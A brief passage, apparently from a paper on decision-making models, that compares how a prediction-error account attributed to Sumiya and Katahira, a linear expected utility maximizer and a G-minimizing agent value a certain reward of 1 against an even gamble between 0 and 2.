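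In the earlier example, a person chooses between a certain reward of 1 and an even gamble between 0 and 2. If the person predicts the average, the gamble always produces a prediction error of size 1, so under Sumiya and Katahira's assumption it should be worth less than the certain reward. An expected utility maximizer with a linear utility is indifferent, and an agent that minimizes G prefers the gamble.
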